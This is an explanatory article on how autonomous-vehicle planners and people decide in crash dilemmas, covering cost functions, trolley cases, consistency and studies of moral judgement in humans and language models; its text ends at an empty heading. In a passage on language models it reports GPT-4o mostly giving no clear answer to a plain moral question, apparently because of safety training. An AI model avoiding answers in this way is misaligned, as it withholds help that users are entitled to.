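# Crash decisions in autonomous vehicles: machine consistency and human moral judgement

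## How an autonomous vehicle chooses, and what a crash dilemma is

An autonomous vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself, at least within a defined area or set of conditions. Nobody on board has to watch the road, unlike in a car with driver assistance, where software steers and brakes but a person remains in charge. AVs share the streets with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, so some will crash, and in a few of those crashes the software's output will affect who gets hurt. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have argued about such cases since the 2010s. Much of the argument compares a rule, fixed or learned in advance, with the judgement of a person, who may care about things other than the number of injuries, such as who caused the danger.

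Driverless cars are already a commercial service. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities in early December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. That same week, Motional removed the safety drivers from its cars in Las Vegas, where Amazon's Zoox also carries passengers. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that its fleet had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and was adding over 4 million each week. Using the state regulator's data, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. Outside the United States, the Chinese firms Pony.ai and WeRide run paid services, according to Liberal.gr's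 *Waymo* (March 2026). Waymo planned to open in London in September, but Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*, found that it had no permit by the middle of that month. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that about 80% of driverless car crashes in the county in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury.

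### One planning cycle

The computer in an AV repeats much the same sequence several times a second. When the car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane street, for example, its cameras pick out signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses, captures the shape of the scene, and radar measures the speed of moving things even in rain or fog. The software merges these readings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist eight metres ahead, an oncoming van and a kerb. It then predicts how the cyclist and the van may move and gives each possibility a probability. The cyclist will most likely ride straight on but might swing out around a drain.

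The planner, the part of the software that determines where the car will go, runs next. It generates candidate paths, each a line along the road with a speed at every point. It scores each path with a cost function, a formula that adds up the path's bad features, and selects the path with the lowest score. The car follows that path for a fraction of a second, and then the cycle begins again with new readings.

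A working cost function has many terms. A toy version with two is enough to show where values come in:

cost of a path = *W* × (probability of a collision) + (seconds of delay)

The weight *W* is the number of seconds of delay that the designers treat as being as bad as one collision. Suppose the planner has found three paths, with these invented figures:

| Path | Probability of a collision | Delay | Cost if *W* = 50,000 | Cost if *W* = 500,000 | Cost if *W* = 5,000,000 |
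|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 5 in 100,000 | 0 s | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
| Cross the centre line and pass wide | 2 in 100,000 | 3 s | 4 | 13 | 103 |
| Stay behind until the street widens | 1 in 100,000 | 20 s | 20.5 | 25 | 70 |

The car squeezes past the cyclist with the smallest weight, pulls out wide with the middle one, and waits with the largest. The sensors, predictions and paths are the same in all three cases. With a weight of 500,000, a collision with a cyclist counts as much as a little under six days of delay, and engineering provides no way to determine whether that weight is right.

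The planner outputs a path, and the same arithmetic that keeps the car centred in its lane on an empty road would also produce its last manoeuvre before a crash. No module in this sequence separately decides whom to kill. The moral choices are made earlier, and some are in the weights, as with *W*, while others are in the limits. A weight allows a large enough gain in convenience to outweigh a small increase in danger, whereas a limit, such as "never mount the pavement", rules out a path whatever its score. Where the planner has learned from recorded driving, the recordings also contain moral choices. If the recorded drivers habitually passed cyclists too closely, a planner that copies them will do so too.

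In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) credit the philosopher Patrick Lin with the general point that deciding how sharply to brake or how to get round a cyclist is already a moral choice about how much risk each road user should bear.

### Rules, optimisation and learning

How easily an outsider could find and question those choices depends on how the developers built the planner. A rule-based planner follows instructions that people wrote down, such as the gap to keep at a given speed, so anyone can read the rules and argue with them. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes this as top-down design, with rules that could be stated in formal logic. He contrasts it with bottom-up design, where a neural network produces the action and contains no explicit rules. A well-known example of the rule-based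 approach is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical safety model from 2017. Its creators set out to show that, if certain assumptions hold, the car's own planning decisions never lead to a dangerous situation. Chen and colleagues note that critics think its assumptions about other road users are too simple for mixed traffic.

A planner built on optimisation uses a cost function instead of a rulebook. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* frames the task as a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state of the world. It therefore assigns probabilities to the possible states and looks for the course of action with the best expected result over time. The essay calls it absurd to place a moral obligation not to kill on the vehicle itself, but not absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives. In the cyclist example, those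 engineers would have to defend their choice of *W*.

A learning-based planner gets its behaviour from examples, trial and error in simulation, or both. Waymo's vehicles now largely work this way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large learned model that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories. Smaller models, trained to reproduce the large one's behaviour, run on board. Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the system drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of skilled human driving, but its driverless miles now far exceed its manual ones.

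Waymo does not rely on the network alone. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo's stated reason is that decisions are hard to explain in a pure end-to-end system, where one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks. The gap between Waymo and those competitors may be smaller than he suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that people greatly exaggerate the difference when they describe Tesla's system as end-to-end and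 Waymo's as dependent on handwritten rules. It points to EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps raw camera data directly to planned trajectories, though Waymo's researchers reported that EMMA was weak at spatial reasoning and took a lot of computation to run.

Planner types can therefore be combined in one system, and the largest services of 2026 do not run on a written rulebook with a section on crashes. In a learned planner, rewards and penalties during training take the place of the cost function. The vehicle then runs on a very large set of numbers, none of which stands for a cyclist's life. Waymo gives no figures for its rewards and penalties in either post, but it does describe another learned model, the Critic, which flags poor driving. The company has tuned it to catch dangerous or unlawful behaviour as well as rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Whoever does the tuning has to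 decide how much comfort to give up for a little more safety, which is the same choice as setting *W*.

### Trolley cases and crash dilemmas

The philosophical discussion started in 1967 with a case much simpler than real traffic. The British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a trolley, or tram, whose brakes have failed. The driver can stay on the same track and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. Keeling takes a version for cars from the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues. In it, an AV is heading for five pedestrians and can either carry on and kill them or swerve and kill its own passenger.

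Keeling calls a situation of this kind a trolley case when it meets four conditions:

1. The AV must choose one of two actions.
2. It knows what the consequences of each action will be.
3. Each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties.
4. The interests of those parties cannot all be satisfied.

The case of the five pedestrians and the passenger fits the definition of a crash dilemma exactly. The car cannot brake while steering for a gap, no pedestrian can jump clear, and someone must die. The description also leaves out who was at fault and whether the manufacturer owes its passenger special protection. Philosophers simplify the case on purpose, much as an experimenter holds conditions fixed, so that they can change one feature and see whether the verdict changes. Foot compared her trolley case with that of a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to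 save five. The numbers are the same, yet most people who accept steering the trolley condemn the surgeon. Foot attributed this difference to the distinction between killing people and failing to save them.

A crash dilemma is a situation in which every manoeuvre open to the vehicle harms someone or puts someone at risk. There may be many such manoeuvres, and their outcomes may be uncertain. Krügel, of the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, and his co-authors restate a common criticism of the trolley literature, that its dilemmas are deterministic whereas road traffic involves risk.

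One of Keeling's examples shows the difference. An AV is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus in the other lane swerves into its path. The AV can brake, and the bus will hit it, or it can swerve and strike the side of the bridge. As told, this is a trolley case. On a real bridge the bus driver might regain control, and the software would have only a probability that this will happen. The standard way to handle such a choice is to list the ways the world might turn out, give each a probability, put a value on what every action would lead to in each, and take the action with the highest expected utility:

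expected utility of an action = sum, over all the ways the world might be, of (probability) × (value of the outcome)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the value is 0 if nobody is hurt, −40 if the car hits the side of the bridge and −100 if it hits the bus head-on. Swerving has a utility of −40 whatever the bus does. If the bus has a 70% chance of staying in the car's lane, braking has an expected utility of 0.7 × (−100) = −70, so swerving is better. If the chance is 30%, braking has an expected utility of −30 and is better. The two options are equal at 40%. Two cars with identical values could therefore do opposite things on the same bridge because one had a worse view of the bus. In the trolley version the probability is 100%, so people can disagree only about the values.

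A cost function is a utility function with the sign reversed, so the option with the lowest cost has the highest utility. Either function can include factors other than injuries. Keeling, for example, defines outcomes broadly enough that the value assigned to a pedestrian's death can depend on whether the car killed the pedestrian or allowed the death to happen.

Waymo says its validation layer blocks any path that risks a collision. In a crash dilemma, every path may risk one, and Waymo does not explain what happens then. The part of its system closest to deliberation is a vision-language model, which interprets unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Waymo says models of this type are too slow for real-time control, so they presumably have little influence on a manoeuvre in the last second before an impact.

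### The moral design problem

Someone had to decide how to arrive at the −40 and the −100. For the −100, that included deciding how to add up the injuries of everyone on the bus and the person in the car. These decisions are part of what Keeling calls the moral design problem, the question of which values a vehicle's decision procedure ought to reflect. The problem arises in crashes where someone is bound to be hurt, and also when a vehicle approaches a crossing where a pedestrian might step out and the planner has to determine how hard to brake. Philosophers disagree about how much trolley cases can help answer the question.

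Philosophers can answer a crash dilemma without writing a program for the vehicle to run. Some have written algorithms for crashes, but Keeling, who defends the use of trolley cases, grants that AVs could not run them. The algorithms require a top-down planner and exact information about how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive. Keeling relies instead on a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a decision procedure, which is a method for working out what to do, and a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an act right. He thinks philosophers should supply the criterion. Engineers and other stakeholders can then ask whether a given weight, limit or set of training data produces driving that satisfies it.

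Most proposals for that criterion come from three families of moral theory. Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends only on how good or bad its results are. In the case of the five pedestrians and the passenger, its simplest form implies that the car should swerve, because one death is better than five.

Deontology holds that people have duties and rights that can make an act wrong even when it would have the best results. A deontologist would consider more than the number of deaths, such as whether the swerve uses the passenger's death as a means of saving the others, or whether the passenger has a claim on the car's protection.

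Contractualism asks which principles everyone affected could accept, or could not reasonably reject, as a basis for living together. The philosopher Derek Leben has turned John Rawls's version into a rule for crashes. The vehicle works out each person's chance of survival under every available action, then takes the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. When every option means certain death for somebody, as with the pedestrians and the passenger, this comparison alone ends in a tie because the lowest chance of survival is always zero.

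## What consistency means, and how consistent people and machines are

A common argument for leaving crash decisions to software is that software is consistent and people are not. Pipa (2017) gives a version of this argument in a conference abstract (*ECEM 2017*). In his group's experiment, people drove a virtual car towards two obstacles and chose which one to hit. Severe time pressure made the pattern of their choices less consistent, which Pipa counts in favour of algorithmic decisions in traffic. But "consistent" can mean at least five things, and a person or a program can be consistent in one sense but not in the others.

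The least demanding kind of consistency is avoiding contradictory verdicts. "The car must swerve" and "the car must not swerve", said about the same moment of the same crash, cannot both be true. People rarely contradict themselves so openly. Usually, a principle they hold conflicts with their judgement about a particular case. Someone who believes that killing one person to save several is always wrong, but also thinks Foot's trolley driver may steer towards the single workman, has to give up one of these beliefs.

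A person can be consistent by treating like cases alike, that is, by giving the same verdict on any two cases that differ only in ways that do not matter. Their verdicts can also be stable, meaning that their verdict on a single case stays the same from one week to the next and when the case is described in other words. Decision theorists usually mean something more technical, that a person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility. Consistency can also mean doing what one says should be done.

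A system can easily have one of these properties without the other. A program that steers left whenever it detects an obstacle is perfectly stable, but it will do so whether that takes it into a hedge or a bus queue.

### Which cases are alike

The demand to treat like cases alike has no content until someone says which features count. Imagine a driver who gives the following verdicts on four crashes, each of which will kill everyone in the car's path:

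| People in the car's lane | People in the path of a swerve | Driver's verdict | Fits "minimise deaths"? | Fits "minimise deaths, but never drive at someone on the pavement"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | One, in the next lane | Swerve | Yes | Yes |
| Five | One, on the pavement | Stay | No | Yes |
| One | Two, in the next lane | Stay | Yes | Yes |
| Ten | One, on the pavement | Stay | No | Yes |

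A person who breaks the rule "minimise deaths" may be following another rule exactly. An observer who assumes that only the number of deaths matters will find this driver wrong half the time, and may blame squeamishness or confusion, but the driver has made no mistakes under the longer rule. The driver's verdicts are the same on both readings, which differ over whether the pavement is morally relevant.

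This defence can be too permissive, because some rule will fit any finite list of verdicts. "Swerve if the case is the first one in the table, otherwise stay" also fits this list. Two checks help to separate a real rule from an excuse. A real rule predicts the driver's verdicts on new cases, such as one with twenty people in the road. It also depends on features that the driver would still defend after someone pointed them out. Many people would defend giving weight to the pavement, where pedestrians have a right to feel safe, but hardly anyone would defend giving weight to the order in which they read the cases.

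Real verdicts show the same ambiguity. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports vote counts from an online game of trolley problems. Of about 15.3 million votes on the standard case, 73% were for pulling the lever, which kills one person and saves five. Support fell to 68% when there were four people on the side track instead of one, and to 38% when the player was the one who would die. Some of these votes were presumably not serious. A strict minimiser of deaths pulls the lever all three times. Many players evidently did not, but "minimise deaths, unless the life lost would be mine" is also a rule, and many moral philosophers think it is permissible to live by it. Every language model that Ding and colleagues tested pulled the lever in all three cases, though this is easier for a model because it has no life to lose.

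### The axioms of expected utility

The expected-utility sense of consistency concerns preferences between options, where an option may be a gamble, such as a 30% chance of a collision and a 70% chance of none. Its main axioms are these:

- Completeness: for any two options A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
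- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" to "B with probability *p*, otherwise C", whatever C is and for every *p* above zero.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern added a further condition, continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. In the 1940s they proved that an agent whose preferences meet all these conditions behaves as though it had given every outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility, calculated as for the bus on the bridge. Conversely, any agent that maximises expected utility meets the conditions. The preferences determine the numbers except for the zero point and the unit, which can be chosen freely, much as they differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

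A planner that scores every path by its expected cost therefore passes the consistency test automatically. The planner that encountered the cyclist passes whatever weight *W* its designers choose, even one that counts a collision as no worse than a second of delay. The theorem concerns whether an agent's preferences are consistent with one another and doesn't determine which outcomes should be assigned high costs.

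A sensible human driver can violate the transitivity axiom. Suppose a driver ignores differences in risk of 3 in 100,000 or less, because they are too small to notice, and picks the quicker path in those cases. The driver would rather squeeze past a cyclist (5 in 100,000, no delay) than pass wide (2 in 100,000, three seconds), and would rather pass wide than stay behind (1 in 100,000, twenty seconds). But the difference in risk between squeezing past and staying behind is 4 in 100,000, which is large enough to notice, so the driver would rather stay behind than squeeze past. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever path the driver takes, he or she prefers another.

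Engineered systems can be inconsistent too, if their designers use limits as well as weights. Suppose a planner discards every path with a collision risk above 4 in 100,000 and takes the quickest of the rest. It discards squeezing past the cyclist and passes wide. If there is also a level crossing just before the cyclist, with a 50% chance that the barrier comes down and stops the car whichever path it has planned, the risk of planning to squeeze past falls to 2.5 in 100,000. That is within the limit, so the planner now chooses to squeeze past. But if the barrier stays up, the planner faces the original choice again and switches to passing wide. Independence rules out this reversal, because the same chance of being stopped was added to both options. An absolute limit such as "never mount the pavement" breaks continuity instead, because no gain, however large, would justify even a tiny chance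 of mounting it.

Designers may still prefer the limit because a regulator can read and check it. There are also moral reasons for breaking an axiom. The economist Peter Diamond pointed out that someone who is indifferent about which of two people gets a benefit may still prefer tossing a coin to picking one, because the coin gives both a chance. Under the independence axiom, that preference is an error.

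### How stable human verdicts are

Nobody defends letting the order of cases affect moral judgements, so order effects are good evidence of inconsistency rather than of an unstated principle. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published an experiment in which more than 300 professional philosophers, along with other academics and people outside universities, judged pairs of related scenarios in different orders. One pair was the lever case and the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Participants who judged the push first were more likely to rate the two acts as morally equivalent. Order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, even though they were supposed to be testing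 such principles against their verdicts.

In a second experiment, reported in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and think about other ways of describing the case before answering. The effects did not shrink, and philosophers who called themselves experts on the issue showed them too.

How researchers ask for a verdict can matter as much as the order. In six studies with 719 participants in total, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that people's ranking of two acts in sacrificial dilemmas could flip when the form of the question changed (*Moral preference reversals*). Consumer researchers have long seen the same pattern in shoppers, who may choose one product but put a higher price on the other.

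In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured how much people's verdicts change over time by giving them the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, one person's death would save five. Participants rated the act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. The second round used different character names to make people less likely to recognise the stories. After exclusions, 288 participants remained.

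The correlation between the two rounds was 0.66, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Helzer and colleagues had found the same correlation in an earlier study. People gave the same rating again in 51% of cases. In about 24% they moved along the scale but stayed on the same side of the middle, and in 11% they moved to or from "neither". In the remaining 14% they switched sides, opposing an act they had favoured or the reverse. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. At that rate, the typical participant would have reversed a little under one of six verdicts within a week.

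Some of those changes may have been improvements. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say that a person who finds a better reason and changes sides is doing what philosophers recommend. The rate of change was 20% for the dilemma they label "gas" but 8% for "transplant", a version of Foot's surgeon, about which most people have a firm view. Their participants' answers were also no less stable than answers to other moral questionnaires, where correlations between rounds have ranged from about 0.44 to 0.82.

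### What people do at the wheel of a virtual car

Researchers can't stage real crashes as experiments, so those who want to observe what people do, put them in simulators. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, describe in full the study that Pipa summarises. They argue that moral judgement depends heavily on context, so a model of ethics for self-driving cars should try to match decisions that people made in the same context. Each trial had two obstacles, chosen at random from a set of objects, animals and humans.

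The team then tested whether the choices fitted a single "value of life" scale. In its simplest form, a model of this kind gives each obstacle a value *v* and predicts:

probability of sparing X and hitting Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*<sub>X</sub> − *v*<sub>Y</sub>))

If a driver values a pedestrian at 4 and a dog at 1 (invented numbers), the difference is 3, and the driver spares the pedestrian 95% of the time. If haste halves the difference, the figure drops to 82%. The ranking is unchanged, but the driver acts against it more often. Pipa reports that simple models with one scale described the drivers' behaviour well. Apart from such slips, their preferences were therefore roughly transitive, and more consistent than the order effects would suggest. The slips under time pressure also give reason to doubt that a driver's last-second swerve expresses a moral view at all.

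In a similar study published in 2019, Faulhaber and colleagues used groups of different sizes and ages and placed some of the figures on a pavement. Drivers mostly spared the larger group, and the pavement made only a limited difference. Most would have disagreed with the imaginary driver in the table above.

Neither result shows whether people do what they say, because testing that requires presenting the same dilemmas in both forms. *How does the method change what we measure?* reports two studies that compared virtual reality with written descriptions of traffic dilemmas. The answers shifted only slightly, and the two methods appeared to measure the same thing. Participants found it easier to put themselves in the scene in the realistic version, rating it 5.1 out of 7 against 4.2 for text. Their preference for inaction seemed slightly weaker in the realistic trials, but the result was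 inconclusive. Being in the driver's seat could make people less willing to leave the default course, or more willing, since from there both options can feel like causing harm. On this evidence, what people say is a fair guide to what they do in a simulator, where they know that nobody will die.

### Whether a machine repeats itself

An ordinary program gives identical outputs for identical inputs, unless its designers have built in randomness. That makes it far more stable than Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants. But an AV never receives exactly the same inputs twice. Rain on a sensor or a parked van hiding part of a wheel slightly changes the estimates that reach the planner.

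In the example of the bus on the bridge, the planner swerves if it estimates a more than 40% chance that the bus will stay in the car's lane, and otherwise brakes. Suppose the true chance is 42% and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The estimate will fall below 40% about a third of the time, so two cars with the same software can do opposite things in the same situation. If the true chance is 70%, they will practically never differ.

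An error near the threshold makes little difference to the planner's score, because braking has an expected utility of −42 and swerving −40. The error may matter a great deal to the people involved, because the two manoeuvres put different people in danger. A lawyer who compared the two crashes afterwards would see that the software had treated similar cases differently, and the engineers could reply only that it had applied one rule to two slightly different readings. Every vehicle in a fleet uses the same rule, so the rule's errors recur throughout the fleet, as its successes do.

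### Language models and the paired-frame test

A learned system has no written rule to inspect, so researchers must infer its consistency from its behaviour. The most thorough tests of moral consistency so far have been on language models, because researchers can test them on written dilemmas thousands of times. The results below show that systems trained on examples can be less consistent than people tend to expect of a computer, but they don't measure what a driving system's planner would do on a road.

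In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, or standard test, for omission bias, a preference for not acting that persists when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped. Each of their 218 scenarios has two versions, or frames, which contain the same two outcomes but differ in which one will happen if nobody intervenes. The following crash case is invented, but it follows their pattern. An AV's brakes have failed on a long hill, and a remote supervisor has a few seconds to overrule the car. It will injure two people if it stays in its lane and one if it swerves.

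In the action frame, the car is going to stay in its lane, and the question is whether the supervisor should make it swerve. In the omission frame, the car is about to swerve, and the question is whether she should stop it. A model answers each question separately, yes or no, which gives four possible pairs:

| "Make it swerve?" | "Stop it from swerving?" | What the answers bring about | Classification |
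|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The car swerves in both frames, and one person is injured | Frame-consistent |
| No | Yes | The car stays in its lane in both frames, and two people are injured | Frame-consistent |
| No | No | Two people are injured in the first frame and one in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | One person is injured in the first frame and two in the second | Action bias |

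Either of the first two pairs shows frame consistency, which means preferring the same outcome however the choice is worded and whichever option counts as acting. A model that prefers the worse outcome both times is still consistent.

Lee and colleagues tested eight models in their main experiment and five more in a supplement. These are some of the results, as percentages of the scenarios:

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
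|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (supplement) | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

Gemini-2.0-Flash had the least omission bias of the eight main models, but it was less consistent overall than Llama-3.1-70B because it often chose to intervene in both frames. In each of three model families, the larger model showed less omission bias than the smaller one. Most of the thirteen models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the highest rates are weak evidence about the newest systems.

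The choice of scenarios also raised the rates. Lee and colleagues started from 680 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas and had a language model rewrite them as pairs, which left 657 usable pairs. Another model answered each pair in the role of five philosophers, including a utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractualist. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least one of these personas steadily favoured one outcome and another steadily favoured the opposite. The eight models averaged 30% omission bias on those pairs, compared with 17% on a random draw from all 657, so they chose inaction more often where the moral theories disagree.

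### How the models compare with people

Lee and colleagues did not test any people. The main source for comparing people with language models is an experiment published in 2025 by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, which also supplied the paired-frame method. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes its four studies. In the first, the researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems of cooperation to four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to 285 people from a representative US sample. The models endorsed doing nothing more often than the people did. In the second, with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The people's answers remained relatively stable, while the models kept favouring inaction and also tended to answer "no" regardless of which choice "no" stood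 for. The models showed both patterns again in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum.

This is the opposite of the usual view that machines are more consistent than people. It is compatible with the order effects and the test-retest results, which concern other kinds of stability. A group's average can stay almost the same when the wording changes, even though many of its members change their minds from week to week.

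The tendency to answer "no" is more complicated than it first looked. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. Answering "yes" to "do you approve?" involves giving a verdict, using a particular word and choosing an option from a particular place in a list, and Huang varied these separately. The largest effect was in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off. The model backed a given course of action 91 percentage points less often when backing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no", though the data for this estimate were incomplete. Most of the effect came from the word and the rest from the order of the options.

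Huang also asked the models to rate each course of action on a numerical scale, in 24 different formats. These ratings were far more consistent, with a spread across formats of between 0.10 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1. When models wrote a decision in their own words and other models classified it, the results agreed closely with the ratings. The models' judgements of most dilemmas therefore seem fairly stable, but forcing a yes or no can distort them. The distortion was greatest where a model was nearly undecided, just as the AV on the bridge is least predictable when the chance is close to 40%.

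Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found similar swings in the original trolley case. When the prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and mostly gave no clear answer. When the prompt asked whether pulling it was morally permissible, GPT-4o answered yes 99% of the time. These are different questions, since an act can be permissible without being what a person should do. But GPT-4o also answered yes every time when Himmelreich kept "Should I" and described the scenario in full instead of naming it. He attributes the 14% figure to safety training, which makes the model avoid giving advice. In the footbridge case, none of GPT-4o's answers endorsed pushing under any of the four wordings.

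Answers also changed over time. The same version of GPT-4o said yes to the same prompt 30% of the time in one test and 14% of the time nine days later. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software that OpenAI runs around the model, but could not confirm it. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", which have no moral relevance.

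### Doing nothing in both frames

Lee and colleagues count answering "no" in both frames as a bias because, they argue, anyone who applies a moral outlook consistently should favour the same outcome in both. They add that their measure does not imply that acting or not acting is morally better. Their argument is right for a consequentialist, but a deontologist may follow a rule about what the supervisor does, such as "never turn a danger onto someone it was not going to hit". Making the car swerve would turn the danger onto the one person, and stopping the swerve would turn it back onto the two, so the rule gives "no" both times. Philosophers disagree about whether such a rule is justified, but a person who follows it is treating like cases alike.

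Other pairs leave less room for this defence. Lee and colleagues showed a model how to write the scenarios with an example about a debt to a close relative. In one frame, the debtor has not begun to repay it. In the other, the debtor has scheduled a bank transfer for the next morning and could still cancel it. Someone who would neither start the payment nor cancel it is not protecting anyone from a redirected danger. The money and the promise are the same in both frames, which differ only in whether the transfer has already been scheduled.

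Several findings suggest that the models' answers reflect habit more than principle. According to Dolan, the models in the 2025 experiment preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, whereas a principled objection to breaking rules should appear only when there is a rule to break. The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without fine-tuning and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. When Lee and colleagues told models to reason step by step before answering, average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, although action bias rose from 6% to 14%. Asking the models to imagine the situation with the default reversed raised omission bias to 57%.

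Part of the measured bias towards omission may be a tendency to answer "no". In OMIT, declining to act always means answering "no", so a model with this tendency would score as biased towards omission even if it did not otherwise favour inaction. Huang's results show that the tendency is strong in some models. A version of the test in which "yes" sometimes meant not acting would help to separate a bias towards "no" from a bias towards inaction.

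The default course has less moral standing in an AV than it may have for a human driver. A driver can say that she did not choose the situation and only declined to make someone else its victim. The AV's software, however, chose the current path itself, in a planning cycle a fraction of a second earlier. Engineers have good reasons to bias a planner against switching paths, since frequent switching makes a car hard to control and hard for others to predict. But a planner that always kept to its current path on that hill would injure two people if the last cycle had picked the lane, and one if it had picked the swerve.

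## What a car that minimises harm would do, and whether it would be fair

Since consistency cannot show which rule a planner should follow, its designers need some other reason for choosing one. Harm minimisation has the simplest defence. Expected harm is the severity of each possible injury multiplied by its probability, summed over everyone affected. A harm-minimising car has only one rule in a crash dilemma, which is to choose the option with the least expected harm. The argument for building such a car has five premises:

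1. The car will do something in a crash dilemma, and its design determines what, so designers cannot avoid the choice by ignoring the case.
2. An injury of a given severity is equally bad whoever suffers it.
3. Harms to different people add up, so two deaths are twice as bad as one.
4. A harm that may or may not happen counts in proportion to its probability.
5. Nothing else about the options matters.

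If all five claims are true, the car should take the option with the least expected harm. Hardly anyone disputes that designers have to choose. Most critics attack the claim that nothing else matters, because it leaves out fairness, rights and constraints (moral limits on how people may cause harm). Others deny that harms to different people can be added together.

In the master's thesis *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, Sell (2023) defends a strong version of the conclusion, in which regulators would require every AV to minimise harm. Sell rejects the alternative of an "ethical knob", a proposed control that would let each user set the car to favour its occupants, favour other people or treat everyone alike. Sell concedes that none of the thesis's arguments proves the case for a compulsory rule, and claims only that the rule passes most of the tests with the least damage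 overall.

### Two pedestrians and two riders

All the figures in the following example are invented. An AV is in the middle lane of a one-way street when two pedestrians step out in front of it. There is a motorcyclist on each side of the car, and only the one on the left is wearing a helmet. The car's passengers are safe whatever it does.

| Option | Chance of a collision | Chance of death for each person hit | People hit | Expected deaths |
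|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 60% | 50% | 2 pedestrians | 0.60 |
| Swerve left | 90% | 30% | 1 rider with a helmet | 0.27 |
| Swerve right | 90% | 50% | 1 rider without a helmet | 0.45 |

If the car counts only deaths, it swerves left. The two swerves are equally likely to end in a collision, so the car swerves towards the rider on the left only because her helmet makes her more likely to survive. The gap between 30% and 50% is realistic, since a 2008 Cochrane review estimated that helmets reduce a motorcyclist's risk of dying in a crash by about 42%.

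The transport researcher Noah Goodall and Patrick Lin both discussed the helmet case in the mid-2010s. In a similar example from Lin, a car that minimises harm would aim for a sturdy Volvo rather than a small Mini Cooper, penalising the Volvo's owner for buying a safe vehicle. Lin compared such software to the targeting algorithms in weapons.

Defenders of harm minimisation can appeal to self-interest. Suppose the four people had to agree on a rule before the crash, and each had an equal chance of ending up in any of the four positions. Each would have a 15% chance of dying if the car brakes, about 11% if it swerves right and about 7% if it swerves left, so all four would vote for swerving left. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning in the 1950s to support utilitarianism. The argument relies on people not knowing which position they will be in, but a rider who always wears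 a helmet knows she will never be the rider without one.

### Penalising caution

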